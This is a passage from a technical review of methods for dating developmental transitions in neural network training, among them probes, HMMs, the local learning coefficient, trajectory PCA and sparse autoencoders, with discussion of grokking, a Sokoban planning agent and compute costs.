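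A control has to target the specific shortcut a probe might use, and word identity is only one possibility. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperform this control.

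Random labels also can't show how much of a probe's score comes from the network's architecture. Even an untrained network mixes its inputs in ways that make some properties easy to read. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) probed eight language models for two properties of geometric constraints. For one property, the probes scored between 0.72 and 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, only slightly above the 0.68 to 0.69 they scored on networks with random weights. For the other, pretraining added much more, between 0.17 and 0.22.

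Even that larger gain came from pretraining putting information already in the input into a form that a linear probe could read. A linear classifier applied directly to the numbers in the problem scored 0.37, but a more flexible one scored about 0.70, roughly as well as the probes on the trained models. In general, activations contain nothing about an input that can't be computed from the input and the weights, so a rise in a probe's score shows when the form of the information changed.

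### Grammar, facts and chess

The first studies to probe large networks throughout training found that much of what the probes measure appears early. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) trained ALBERT, a compact model that learns by filling in masked words, for a million steps. They used linear probes, citing the work on selectivity. Scores for two syntactic tasks, labelling parts of speech and phrases, rose quickly in the first 100,000 steps and then only fluctuated. Scores for semantic roles (who did what to whom) peaked at around 150,000 steps and then declined slightly.

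These curves come only from the eighth layer, and the decline does not show that the model forgot semantic roles. The information may have moved to another layer or become harder to read linearly. Chiang and colleagues found that layers developed differently. In layers near the output, part-of-speech scores started lower than in earlier layers, rose steeply, and declined after their peak. The model also did not get worse overall. Its average score after fine-tuning on a standard set of language tasks was 80.2 at 250,000 steps and 81.5 at the end.

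In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) let each probe learn a weighted mix of all layers so that it didn't depend on a single layer. The mix can follow information that moves between layers, but it hides the move. They retrained RoBERTa, another masked-word model, and probed about 62 checkpoints. They also gave the model tests that need no probe, such as whether it assigns a higher probability to "These casseroles disgust Kayla" than to "These casseroles disgusts Kayla".

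The model learned grammar early by both measures. The average score of the trained probes made 97% of its improvement within the first 20% of training, and the model learned subject–verb agreement at least as fast on the test without a probe. The second result strengthens the evidence from the first because a probe's own learning can't explain it. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of training to make the same share of its improvement, and on many reasoning tests it improved little. On one reasoning test, which asks whether something happens always, sometimes or never, the model did best before any training.

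Liu and colleagues describe the 97% figure as a share of the improvement, but define their measure as a share of the maximum score. If a probe scores 80% on an untrained network and 95% at its best, 97% of the maximum is 92.2%, which is 81% of the improvement. A property that a probe can already read easily from an untrained network will therefore seem to be learned sooner.

AlphaZero is a harder test of whether networks acquire human concepts, because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used concepts from a conventional chess program's evaluation function, ranging from the presence of a passed pawn to an overall score for the position. They probed for every concept in every block of layers at many checkpoints, and compared these probes with ones given only the network's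 input. For many concepts, the probes on activations predicted better than the probes on the input.

Many concepts became readable at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. McGrath and colleagues state that this shared timing is a correlation. A better general representation of the board could make dozens of concepts easier to read at once, whether or not the network used them to pick moves.

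"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" also used human concepts to predict the network's evaluation of a position, which comes closer to testing whether the network uses those concepts. Early in training, the value of the pieces on the board predicted the evaluation best. King safety and mobility became important predictors only relatively late. This is still a correlation, but it is with the network's output, and it suggests that a concept may become readable by a probe at one point in training and start to matter to the evaluation at another.

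### A game-playing agent that plans

The most thorough study of a probed mechanism concerns planning in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. The agent had no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. Its network has three recurrent layers and runs through them three times before each move. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square of the board.

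If the agent plans, its activations should contain what it intends to do. Bush and colleagues probed for two concepts on each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- the direction in which it will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The labels come from what the agent does in the rest of the game. A probe for one square reads only that square's 32 numbers, so it has just 160 weights.

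For most squares the answer is "never", so Bush and colleagues scored the probes by their average F1 over the five answers. Probes on the last layer's activations scored about 0.85 for the agent's movements and 0.87 for the boxes, while probes on the raw contents of the square scored only 0.23 and 0.25. This baseline is weak because the contents of one square give little information about the rest of the board. An untrained agent would be a harder comparison, since even random weights would carry some information from square to square. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the probes' input raised the baselines to 0.46 and 0.52, but improved the probes on the activations much less. So the agent seems to store its intentions for a square in the activations at that square.

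The method also ruled out the possibility that the agent plans by storing a list of moves, such as left, left, up. Even with access to the whole layer, probes predicted the agent's move a given number of steps ahead only slightly better than probes on the raw board did.

The decoded arrows usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Over successive passes through the network, these paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and sometimes change when two boxes' paths lead to the same target. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate with each pass. In puzzles where the obvious first push blocks a corridor, the agent needed more steps standing still when the corridor was longer. It solved at least half of the puzzles with two-square corridors without any such steps,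 but needed three to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors. A search that works backward from the far end of the corridor would behave like this.

### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 puzzles in which it could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" at the squares of the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent then solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

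| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did better than one might expect, and their success rate for the agent's path varied by more than 30 percentage points between vectors. Any disturbance along the short route may sometimes steer the agent away from it. The interventions were less successful when they changed only the start of the long route and left the short one alone, especially for the agent's own path.

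Bush and colleagues also made 200 puzzles that the agent never solved unless it had time to think. Adding the vector for a good first push, or for stepping into the corridor, let it solve some of them without that time. This result is harder to explain as a disturbance, because damage to the network would be unlikely to improve its play. The effect depended on the layer, though. In the second layer, changing the box's route worked no better than adding random vectors, while changing the agent's path was highly successful.

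### When the plans appeared

Bush and colleagues then trained new probes at 50 checkpoints, taken every million moves over the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training moves. At each checkpoint they also counted how many of 1,000 puzzles the agent could solve with five steps of thinking time but not without. Checkpoints with higher probe scores gained more from thinking time. The benefit became reliable only once the probes could decode the agent's plans fairly well.

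The probes would have needed retraining here even without rotation, because the labels describe the agent's own future moves and change whenever the agent plays differently. Early in training, the agent's moves are partly random, which limits how well any probe can predict them. Some of the rise in the probe scores may therefore reflect steadier play. Both curves also rise early in a single run, so the 50 checkpoints are much weaker evidence than 50 separate agents would be.

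A second comparison partly addresses this problem. At each checkpoint, Bush and colleagues measured how much the probe score improved between the first and last passes of the thinking time. Subtracting the first score removes much of the effect of steadier play, because both scores come from the same agent. This improvement also appeared early in training, around when the extra time began to help the agent solve more puzzles. It is better evidence that the agent had started to use that time to refine plans.

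The interventions, however, used only the fully trained agent, so they show that it relies on the plans but not when it began to. A natural next step would be to repeat them at all 50 checkpoints, counting how often the agent sets off along the long route rather than how often it solves the puzzle that way. Requiring a solution would be too strict early in training, when the agent can't solve most puzzles by any route.

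### Information that a model can't report

In the Sokoban agent, the readable plans and the behaviour developed together. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between what a probe could read and what the model did in OLMo 3, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They gave the 32-billion-parameter model nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked it which sentence had been altered. A linear probe answered the same question from the activations at the position just before the model's reply. Random guessing would be correct 11.1% of the time.

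At the first checkpoint after the start of training, at 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time and the model 11.1%. In the released model, which has trained on trillions of tokens, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe could therefore read the information almost perfectly long before the model could report it.

Much of this information was readable even before the network was trained. At step 0, the probe scored 37.2%, compared with 11.3% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In a separate experiment on randomly initialised networks with no question in the prompt, a probe could identify the sentence 21.5% of the time after 256 further tokens. Attention with random weights is apparently enough to spread a trace of the disturbance through the text. Because the information is readable from the start, comparing checkpoints can only show when it becomes easy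 to read.

The size of the gap also depends on the set-up. The 89.6% comes from a vector four times as long as typical activations, added after the first of the model's 64 layers. Rubin and colleagues chose this setting because the released model answered best with it. When they added the vector six layers later, the released model was right only 37.7% of the time and the probe 83.1%. A researcher who tried only the later layer might have concluded that the model never learned to report the change properly.

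The probe also has an advantage because it learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model had to answer with none. An early checkpoint may fail because it can't follow a question about numbered sentences, even if it could otherwise use the information. Asking it an equally simple question about the text itself would help to distinguish this problem from an inability to use the information. Rubin and colleagues also say that their comparison doesn't show whether the model's correct answers rely on the features the probe reads.

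They also tested fixed probes on new text instead of new checkpoints. In the random networks, a fixed probe scored 20.6% to 28.9% on new numbered sentences, but only about chance when they removed the numbering. A fixed probe's score can therefore drop because the input's format changed, not only because the network did, so tracking a probe through training requires identical prompts at every checkpoint.

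### The order in which skills emerge

Using behaviour to date when a skill emerges also has problems. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* tested 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones on models from four families, using about 20 checkpoints for each. The simple tasks include copying a string, forming a plural and translating a word. The composite tasks chain simple ones together, such as forming a plural and then putting it in capitals. The paper dates a task's emergence to the first checkpoint where accuracy passes a threshold.

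Models with different sizes and training data acquired the skills in a similar order. Copying came first, then simple operations on strings, then grammatical forms, then translation, with multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning near the end. But how similar the orders look depends heavily on the threshold:

| A skill has emerged when accuracy reaches | Average rank correlation between models | Lowest correlation |
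|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 80%, for three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| half of the model's own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 80% of the model's own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The paper's explanation is that a weak model can reach a given share of its own best score without doing well at the task. Some of the tasks have only 20 questions. If a model's best result on one of them is two correct answers, it reaches half of that score with its first correct answer, which may be luck.

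The higher correlations for fixed thresholds may be partly inflated, though, because the study ties all the tasks that a model never masters for last place. Two models that fail the same hard tasks therefore agree on those tasks, even if they learned skills in different orders. Widely spaced checkpoints add ties among the earliest skills. Olsson and colleagues' models formed induction heads within the first 5 billion tokens, and several skills that appear that early could share the first checkpoint.

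The choice of threshold can reverse the order in which two skills appear to emerge in one model. Suppose accuracy on task X is 20%, 55%, 60% and 62% at four checkpoints, and accuracy on task Y is 5%, 30%, 75% and 95%. At a threshold of 50%, X emerges first. At 80%, Y emerges at the last checkpoint and X never does.

The study also tested whether composite skills emerge after their parts. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either part. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three before both. All three involve giving the first letter of a text. The simple version of that task can take a whole sentence as input, while the composite versions use single words, so the supposed part may sometimes be the harder task. Any test of a skill uses a particular format, so the measured date of emergence depends on the format as well as the skill.

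Task accuracy doesn't show what happens inside the network, but the study linked it to the network's activations. It extracted a vector for each task from the activations on correctly answered examples. Tasks with similar vectors tended to have similar learning curves, closely enough to predict a composite task's curve from those of the other tasks, with an R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model. This suggests that some tasks share mechanisms, although tasks of similar difficulty or format could also have similar vectors.

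### Three dates for one mechanism

A mechanism can therefore be dated in at least three ways. The information it relies on becomes decodable when a retrained probe clearly beats its controls. The network is using that information when changing it changes the output in the expected way. The information shows in behaviour when the network passes a test that depends on it. Most of the studies above give the first and third dates, but none gives the second.

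The dates don't always come in that order. A linear probe may detect information only after the network has started using it, because the information may be in a nonlinear form or in a layer nobody probed. For example, the object-counting vision transformers used information in their middle layers that probes could barely read.

The choice of thresholds can also create the entire gap between the date a skill becomes decodable and the date it appears in behaviour. Suppose one mechanism raises a probe's score and the model's accuracy together at a steady rate over 10,000 training steps. A researcher who dates decodability at 5% of the rise and behaviour at 80% will find a gap of 7,500 steps, even though the two rose together. Dating both at the same percentage of each curve's own rise avoids this. Such relative thresholds worked badly for comparing skills across models, but they suit two measurements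 of one skill in one model, provided that both end up well above chance.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) compares three training dates for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M: when a probe can decode the subject's number, when the model starts choosing the right verb form, and when "Concept Energy", a signal based on the geometry of the loss, peaks. The peak comes before the change in behaviour, but the method takes the earliest peak that qualifies, which favours an early date. A peak also doesn't show that the model uses the subject's number. Dating that would require reversing the number at a series of checkpoints, along the direction that each checkpoint's own probe finds, and recording when the model starts to switch its verbs.

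## Which methods find the same transitions when run on the same training?

To compare methods on one training run, a researcher has to identify the training steps at which each method's curve shows a transition. If the rule for identifying them differs between methods, the methods can seem to disagree even when their curves changed at the same time. A hidden Markov model (HMM) avoids this by applying the same rule to any series of measurements.

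### From a curve to dated states

In a hidden Markov model (HMM), each checkpoint is in one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own normal distribution of measurements, and the probability of moving from one state to another between checkpoints depends only on those two states. Fitting the model means choosing the distributions and probabilities that make the recorded measurements most likely. The fitted model then assigns a state to each checkpoint, and each change of state counts as a transition, dated to the checkpoint where it occurs.

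Suppose a measurement averages 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the state stays the same 90% of the time. A reading of z adds 4z − 8 to the log-likelihood of state 2 relative to state 1, while each change of state subtracts ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If all readings are near 0 except for a single 3, moving to state 2 and back adds 4 and subtracts 4.4, so the model assigns the outlier to state 1. If there are two consecutive readings of 3, the same move adds 8 and still subtracts 4.4, so the model assigns both to state 2.

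Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, applied HMMs to 14 statistics of a network's weights, such as their average size and variance. They rescaled each statistic to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and fitted one HMM to many runs of the same task with different random seeds. They chose the number of states with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a better fit and penalises extra parameters.

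One of their tasks was addition modulo 113, where 100 + 20 gives 7. Networks trained on some of the sums often memorise them first, then much later, and quite suddenly, start getting the held-out sums right. This delayed generalisation is called grokking. It is a convenient test for detection methods because accuracy on the held-out sums shows when it happens.

All 40 runs started in state 1 and reached low loss in state 3. The fastest runs went straight from state 1 to state 3, while slower ones passed through state 2, or through state 5 and then state 2. The L2 norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, fell by 1.68 standard deviations when a run moved from state 1 to state 3, by 0.59 when it moved to state 2, and by 2.08 when it moved to state 5. An HMM fitted to several runs can therefore show whether they developed in the same way, which can't be seen from a list of when transitions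 happened.

The HMM also missed the point at which the networks memorised the training sums. The training loss fell to nearly zero, but the networks were still in state 1, so there was no boundary.

The opposite error is likely when a measurement changes smoothly. Suppose a measurement rises at a constant rate, without noise, over 1,000 checkpoints. Splitting the run into two states at the midpoint halves the standard deviation within each, which raises the log-likelihood by about 1,000 × ln 2, or 693. The BIC penalty for the extra parameters is less than 20 on the same scale, so BIC selects two states even though the measurement rose at the same rate throughout.

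This may explain Hu and colleagues' results for an image classifier. All 40 runs passed through the same states in the same order, and the weight norms rose at every change of state. Hu and colleagues describe learning in these runs as smooth, so the boundaries between states may only divide a steady change into segments.

*How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* applied two methods to one modular-addition run. An HMM fitted to weight statistics found three states that roughly match memorisation, generalisation and convergence. The path from PCA of held-out losses changed direction exactly when the held-out loss dropped, which is almost guaranteed because the PCA was computed from those losses. The HMM result is more informative because the HMM was fitted without losses, but it comes from a single run with one very large transition.

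### Fifty-three measures with one detector

*Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures* fitted HMMs to each of its 53 measures on modular addition and on a new multilingual version of it, in which the share of each language in the training data controls how much the transitions overlap. Prediction entropy, PCA effective dimension and the LLC were most consistently among the best measures.

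Prediction entropy measures how uncertain the model is. For output probabilities p, it is −Σ p ln p, usually averaged over many inputs. With 113 possible answers, it ranges from 0 for complete certainty to ln 113, or about 4.7 nats, for a uniform guess. It can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, but it stays the same if the model assigns the same probabilities to different answers. For example, probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10% have the same entropy as 50%, 10% and 40%.

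Effective dimension measures how many directions the activations vary in. A common formula is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along principal component i. Ten components with equal variance give 10. If one has a variance of 91 and the other nine have a variance of 1, the result is about 1.2. Like CKA, this measure therefore responds mainly to the largest directions, and it can fall because one existing feature grew.

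The paper's abstract gives this ranking without scores, so the best measures may be only slightly better than the rest. The abstract also omits the names of the models, the number of seeds, and the ranks of similarity and weight measures. The ranking covers only measures that give one number per checkpoint, so it does not apply to loss clusters, POLCA or crosscoders, which give many curves per run.

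Overlapping transitions made all 53 measures less reliable, and they had the same effect on an HMM fitted directly to validation accuracy. The paper takes this as a hint that the HMM may be the cause. For example, suppose that accuracy in language A rises steadily from 0% to 100% between steps 1,000 and 3,000, and accuracy in language B does the same between steps 2,000 and 4,000. If the test has equal numbers of questions in each, overall accuracy is 0% at step 1,000, 25% at step 2,000, 75% at step 3,000 and 100% at step 4,000. Because accuracy doesn't level off between the two transitions, an HMM whose states each have a constant average may report only one transition, or put the boundaries between states at steps that match neither language's transition.

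A measure's rank in this comparison partly reflects how well its curve suits an HMM. A measure that rises in clear steps has an advantage over one that contains the same information in a gradual slope. Repeating the comparison with a detector that looks for changes in slope would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of detector.

### Trajectory PCA and the LLC, date by date

The first version of the paper by Hoogland and colleagues gives dates from both the LLC and trajectory PCA for the same two training runs. The LLC dates mark plateaus in its curve, and the PCA dates mark "forms" that the outputs seem to circle. The paper also gives the range of steps over which each form influences the outputs.

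| Model | LLC boundary | PCA date | Range of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | none | |
| Language | 6,500 | 7,000 | 6,500–10,000 |
| Language | 8,500 | none | |
| Language | 17,000 | 17,700 | 17,500–25,000 |
| Regression | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,800–2,600 |
| Regression | 40,000 | 34,500 | 30,000–40,000 |
| Regression | 126,000 | 106,100 | 90,000–125,000 |
| Regression | none | 168,900 | 150,000–190,000 |
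| Regression | 320,000 | none | |

In the language model, both PCA dates are within 8% of an LLC boundary. Two dates placed at random in the 50,000 steps would both be this close to one of the four boundaries about 1% of the time, on either an ordinary or a logarithmic time axis. This is encouraging, although the 8% tolerance was chosen after seeing the dates. The researchers also didn't analyse forms in the last stage.

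The match in the regression model is much weaker. Two of the four PCA dates are within a factor of 1.19 of an LLC boundary. Four dates placed at random between steps 100 and 500,000 would match at least this well about 12% of the time on a logarithmic axis and about 40% of the time on a linear one. Counting the PCA date of 2,500 as a match for the boundary at 1,000 would require allowing a factor of 2.5, and most of the run is within that factor of some boundary.

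The differences also vary in direction. In the language model, the PCA dates are 500 and 700 steps after the boundaries. In the regression model, one PCA date is 1,500 steps after its boundary, and two are 5,500 and 19,900 steps before theirs. We therefore cannot use a date from one method to correct a date from the other.

Trajectory PCA gives no separate date for the boundary at step 8,500, between the stage when previous-token heads form and the stage when induction heads form. A previous-token head may barely affect the outputs until an induction head uses it, so a method based on outputs could easily treat the two as one event. The range of influence of the form at step 7,000 includes both boundaries, which fits this explanation. Trajectory PCA also gives no date at step 900, which is harder to explain because the model's predictions were changing substantially as it learned bigrams.

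Hoogland and colleagues interpret the form at step 168,900 as a sign of a possible substage. A looser definition of a plateau adds candidate boundaries on the LLC curve at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000. They say the forms support some of these substages, because each form's range of influence falls within a single substage. But these substages are long, so a short range placed at random would often fall within one too.

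### What agreement can prove

Agreement between two methods makes a transition more likely to be real only to the extent that the methods make different mistakes. Suppose a run has 100 intervals between checkpoints, four of which contain transitions. Each method flags three of the four, and also flags 5% of the other 96 intervals. A flag from one method is correct 38% of the time. If the methods' errors are independent, a flag from both is correct 90% of the time. But if half of each method's false alarms have a common cause, such as a change in learning rate, this falls to 48%, only a little better than a flag from one method.

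The LLC and trajectory PCA use the same checkpoints from one training run, so anything that speeds up or slows down training can affect both. But they measure different things, so their errors should not all coincide, and a false alarm in one is less likely to appear in the other. This is a reason to combine different kinds of measures, as Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) do with geometric, informational and linguistic signals in *TRACE for Tracking the Emergence of Semantic Representations in Transformers*.

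Researchers also have to decide in advance how close two transitions must be to count as a match. In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues count two of the four boundaries in the regression model as visible in the curvature of the loss. In the later version they count only one, although they describe the curvature in the same words, as turning down at about step 20,000 and up again at about step 120,000. The second turn matches the LLC boundary at step 126,000 only if the standard allows a gap of about 6,000 steps.

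Disagreement between methods is hard to interpret without an independent record of what the network learned. In a one-layer language model, Hoogland and colleagues found that the LLC dropped between steps 400 and 900, which created an extra stage boundary. The model's behaviour changed at step 900 much as the two-layer model's did, but they did not investigate the drop closely. The drop could be a false alarm, or it could reflect a change that their other measures did not detect.

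A run in which the transition never happens is a useful control. *Less is More* (2025) trained transformers on modular addition and compared the runs that grokked with those that did not. It estimated the local dimension of the activations, the number of directions in which a point's nearest neighbours spread out. On the training data, this dimension fell markedly in the runs that grokked. The comparison is better evidence than a match in a single run, because ordinary drift should occur in both groups.

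### Other comparisons on grokking

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tracked the LLC, losses, accuracies and the trace of the Hessian (a measure of total curvature) on addition modulo 53, averaging the results over 100 seeds. After the network had memorised the training sums, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on held-out sums increased. The researchers estimated the LLC only from training data, so this agreement does not result from using the held-out sums in the estimate.

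The Hessian trace followed the LLC closely until the network generalised. After that, the LLC kept falling and then levelled off, while the trace rose, although accuracy no longer changed. The paper suggests that weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, was simplifying the network while making the loss steeper in the directions that still mattered. The curvature and LLC of the regression transformer also diverged late in training. So the two measures may agree on a large transition but place later changes at different points in training.

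The average curves could peak together even if the LLC turned before the trace in half of the runs and after it in the other half. Comparing when the two turn within each run would show how often they agree.

A high correlation between two curves does not show that they have the same dates either. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compared the LLC with a count of features from a sparse autoencoder, also on addition modulo 53. They computed the share pᵢ of total activation that each feature accounts for, and defined the effective number of features as

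F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

F is an effective count of features, so four equally active features give F = 4, and rarely or weakly active features add little. F had a correlation of 0.908 with the local learning coefficient (LLC). But F dropped sharply when the network generalised, around epoch 60, while the LLC rose early and then declined smoothly.

Curves with very different shapes can have a correlation of this size. For example, a straight line that falls throughout training has a correlation of √3/2, or about 0.87, with a curve that drops once, exactly halfway through. Only the second curve has a transition that can be dated. In this experiment, the feature count gave the clearer date, but it could do so partly because one change dominated the network. In a language model with thousands of features, a rare new one would hardly affect F.

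As with probes, the chosen threshold affects the date. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) dates grokking to when median held-out accuracy reaches 90%. It dates compression to when the effective rank of the weights, a count of their important directions, has completed 90% of the fall that remains after grokking. The compression date is therefore later by definition. Using the start of the fall in rank instead could put compression before grokking on the same curve.

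Some measures change direction more than once for each transition. According to the review in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), local complexity, which measures how densely a network divides up its input space, falls, rises and falls again in every grokking example studied. A detector that flagged each change of direction would report at least two events where accuracy shows one generalisation.

Weight norms have a different problem, because weight decay can lower them whether or not a new mechanism is forming. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) therefore tracks the norm in runs with weight decay turned off. This rules out weight decay as the cause of a change in the norm, but it also changes the training the researcher wanted to study. The norm does affect grokking, though. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* cites earlier work showing that setting the norm directly can shorten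 or remove the delay.

Measures with similar names may not be interchangeable. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model’s Lifetime* finds that linear and nonlinear dimension capture complementary aspects of the data. Suppose a network represents the numbers from 0 to 112 by their positions around five circles, going around each a different number of times. The numbers lie along a single closed curve, so their local dimension is 1. But the curve spreads over ten directions, so if the circles are the same size, the PCA effective dimension is 10. If the network stopped using four of the circles, the PCA dimension would fall from 10 to 2 while the local dimension stayed at 1.

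### Where no direct comparison exists

No published work seems to compare the transition dates that CKA and the LLC give for the same run. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) provides the closest evidence about CKA's sensitivity. It trained recurrent networks on different parts of a combined task and compared each group with networks trained on the whole task. Dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how activations evolve over time, captured how the networks built up the combined task, while CKA and Procrustes distance did not. Two networks can produce similar sets of activations that evolve differently, so a score that ignores this evolution can miss a new computation. The result may not apply to transformers, where the activations at one layer are not successive states of a single recurrent system.

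The table below collects evidence from separate experiments. Its last column shows which methods researchers have compared with the LLC on the same training.

| Method | Detects | Misses | Can falsely report | Direct comparison with the LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC of the whole network | Changes in degeneracy, including some that are hard to see in the loss | Overlapping changes and the early assembly of a circuit | Changes caused by sampler settings | Not applicable |
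| Hessian trace | Large changes in curvature, including grokking | Most LLC boundaries in the regression model | Possibly the late rise after grokking | Grokking and the regression model |
| Trajectory PCA | Changes in the direction in which outputs move | Two of four LLC boundaries in the language model | Turns that also occur in a random walk | One language model and one regression model |
| HMM on weight statistics | The move from memorising to generalising | Memorisation in modular addition | Steps in a smooth drift | None known |
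| Prediction entropy | Changes in confidence | Changes of answer at the same confidence | General changes in confidence without a new mechanism | Ranking among 53 measures |
| PCA effective dimension | Changes in how many directions carry most of the variance | Rare or weak features | Growth of an existing feature | Ranking among 53 measures |
| Clusters of per-token losses | Groups of tokens whose losses fall together | Rare skills and changes that don't affect the loss | Unrelated tokens that are equally rare | None known |
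| POLCA | Skills hidden in the total loss, such as carrying | Skills outside the chosen directions | Changes that depend on the choice of directions | None known |
| CKA | Broad changes in a layer's activations | Rare features and changes in how later layers use the activations | Growth of an existing feature, or a few outliers | None known |
| Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders | Individual new features | Features that the dictionary leaves out | Births caused by retraining or by the sparsity penalty | Feature counts on one grokking task; none known for crosscoders |
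| Retrained probes | When a chosen property becomes easy to read | Properties that nobody thought to test | Information that the network doesn't use | None known |

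## What does each method cost?

When several methods are applied to one training run, each uses compute at every checkpoint, and the amounts differ by a factor of thousands. A rough count of arithmetic operations is enough to compare them. When a network with N weights processes a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about 2N operations per token. Computing a gradient also requires a backward pass, which takes about 4N more, for a total of about 6N per token. Half of the backward pass carries the error back through the layers, and the other half calculates the slope for each weight.

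This count leaves out hardware efficiency and the part of attention that grows with context length, which adds about 3% for Pythia-1B with a 1,024-token context. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) compared a similar count with recorded running times. A 65.6% saving in the count was a 59.9% saving in running time, and one plan with a slightly lower count took 11.1% longer to run. The counts below are therefore too rough for differences of 10% or 20% to matter much, but differences of a hundredfold or more are still meaningful.

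### What one forward pass provides

These estimates assume a model like Pythia-1B, with 1 billion weights, 154 checkpoints and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Recording one checkpoint's losses on 100,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or one second on a GPU that performs that many per second. We call this one pass. A checkpoint stored at 2 bytes per weight is 2 GB, so downloading it at 100 MB per second takes 20 seconds, or 20 times as long as one pass.

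The losses take up 0.4 MB per checkpoint. Full logits take up 10 GB per checkpoint, or 1.5 TB for all 154, because Pythia-1B produces 50,304 logits per token. Few analyses need to store them all. The trajectory PCA of Hoogland and colleagues used one logit for each of 10,000 tokens, and a program that computes distances between output distributions can discard each batch of logits after computing the distance, as long as both checkpoints fit in memory.

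CKA uses activations from the same forward pass. For n tokens and p neurons, its main calculation takes 2np² operations per pair of checkpoints, while a forward pass on those tokens takes 2nN, where N is the number of parameters. The ratio is p²/N, about 0.4% here. Comparing all 11,781 pairs of checkpoints in all 16 layers on 10,000 tokens would take under two minutes of computation, including the forward passes.

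Probes need almost as little compute. Ten thousand labelled examples of 20 tokens take two passes, and fitting a linear probe to the stored activations adds almost nothing. He et al. put the total for their probes, controls, baselines and figures at no more than 4 GPU-hours. Two of their controls don't require running the network, because they replace the activations with random numbers or with counts of the words in the prompt.

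Labeling can take much more work. Sentences built from a list of singular and plural nouns can be labeled automatically, but labeling 10,000 examples by hand at 30 seconds each takes about 83 hours. The same labels can then be reused for every checkpoint.

### Dictionaries need far more text

Training a sparse autoencoder on 300 million tokens takes 3,000 passes to produce the activations. With 16,384 features, the autoencoder has about 67 million weights, and training them adds roughly 20%. The total for each checkpoint is 3,600 passes, or an hour on the example GPU. A crosscoder doesn't avoid the repeated passes, because each token has to go through every checkpoint the crosscoder covers. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, training took about 6 hours on one A100 GPU for two checkpoints and about 12 for three.

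Storing those activations would take 1.2 TB per layer and checkpoint. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training feature dictionaries, can either store activations or recompute them as needed. Storing is more efficient if training goes through the same activations several times. The library's example dictionary is a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers. Training it for one version of a 1-billion-weight model took 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. By the count above, the dictionary has about 20 times as many weights as the model. Repeating this training for 154 checkpoints would take about 21,000 GPU-hours.

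The text-free dictionaries that He and colleagues fitted to the unembedding matrix needed much less compute. Fitting them to 32 checkpoints took up to 12 GPU-hours for Pythia-1B and 16 to 32 for Pythia-6.9B. However, these dictionaries describe only that matrix.

Someone also has to interpret the features. At a minute each, 16,384 features would take 273 hours, so it makes sense to interpret only those whose curves change during the period of interest.

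### POLCA and the price of curvature

POLCA requires the slope of every token's loss along every direction. One way to compute these slopes is to carry a small change in the weights forward through the network along with the text, which takes about 6N operations per token and direction. For 100,000 tokens and 50 directions, this takes about as much compute per checkpoint as 150 forward passes over those tokens.

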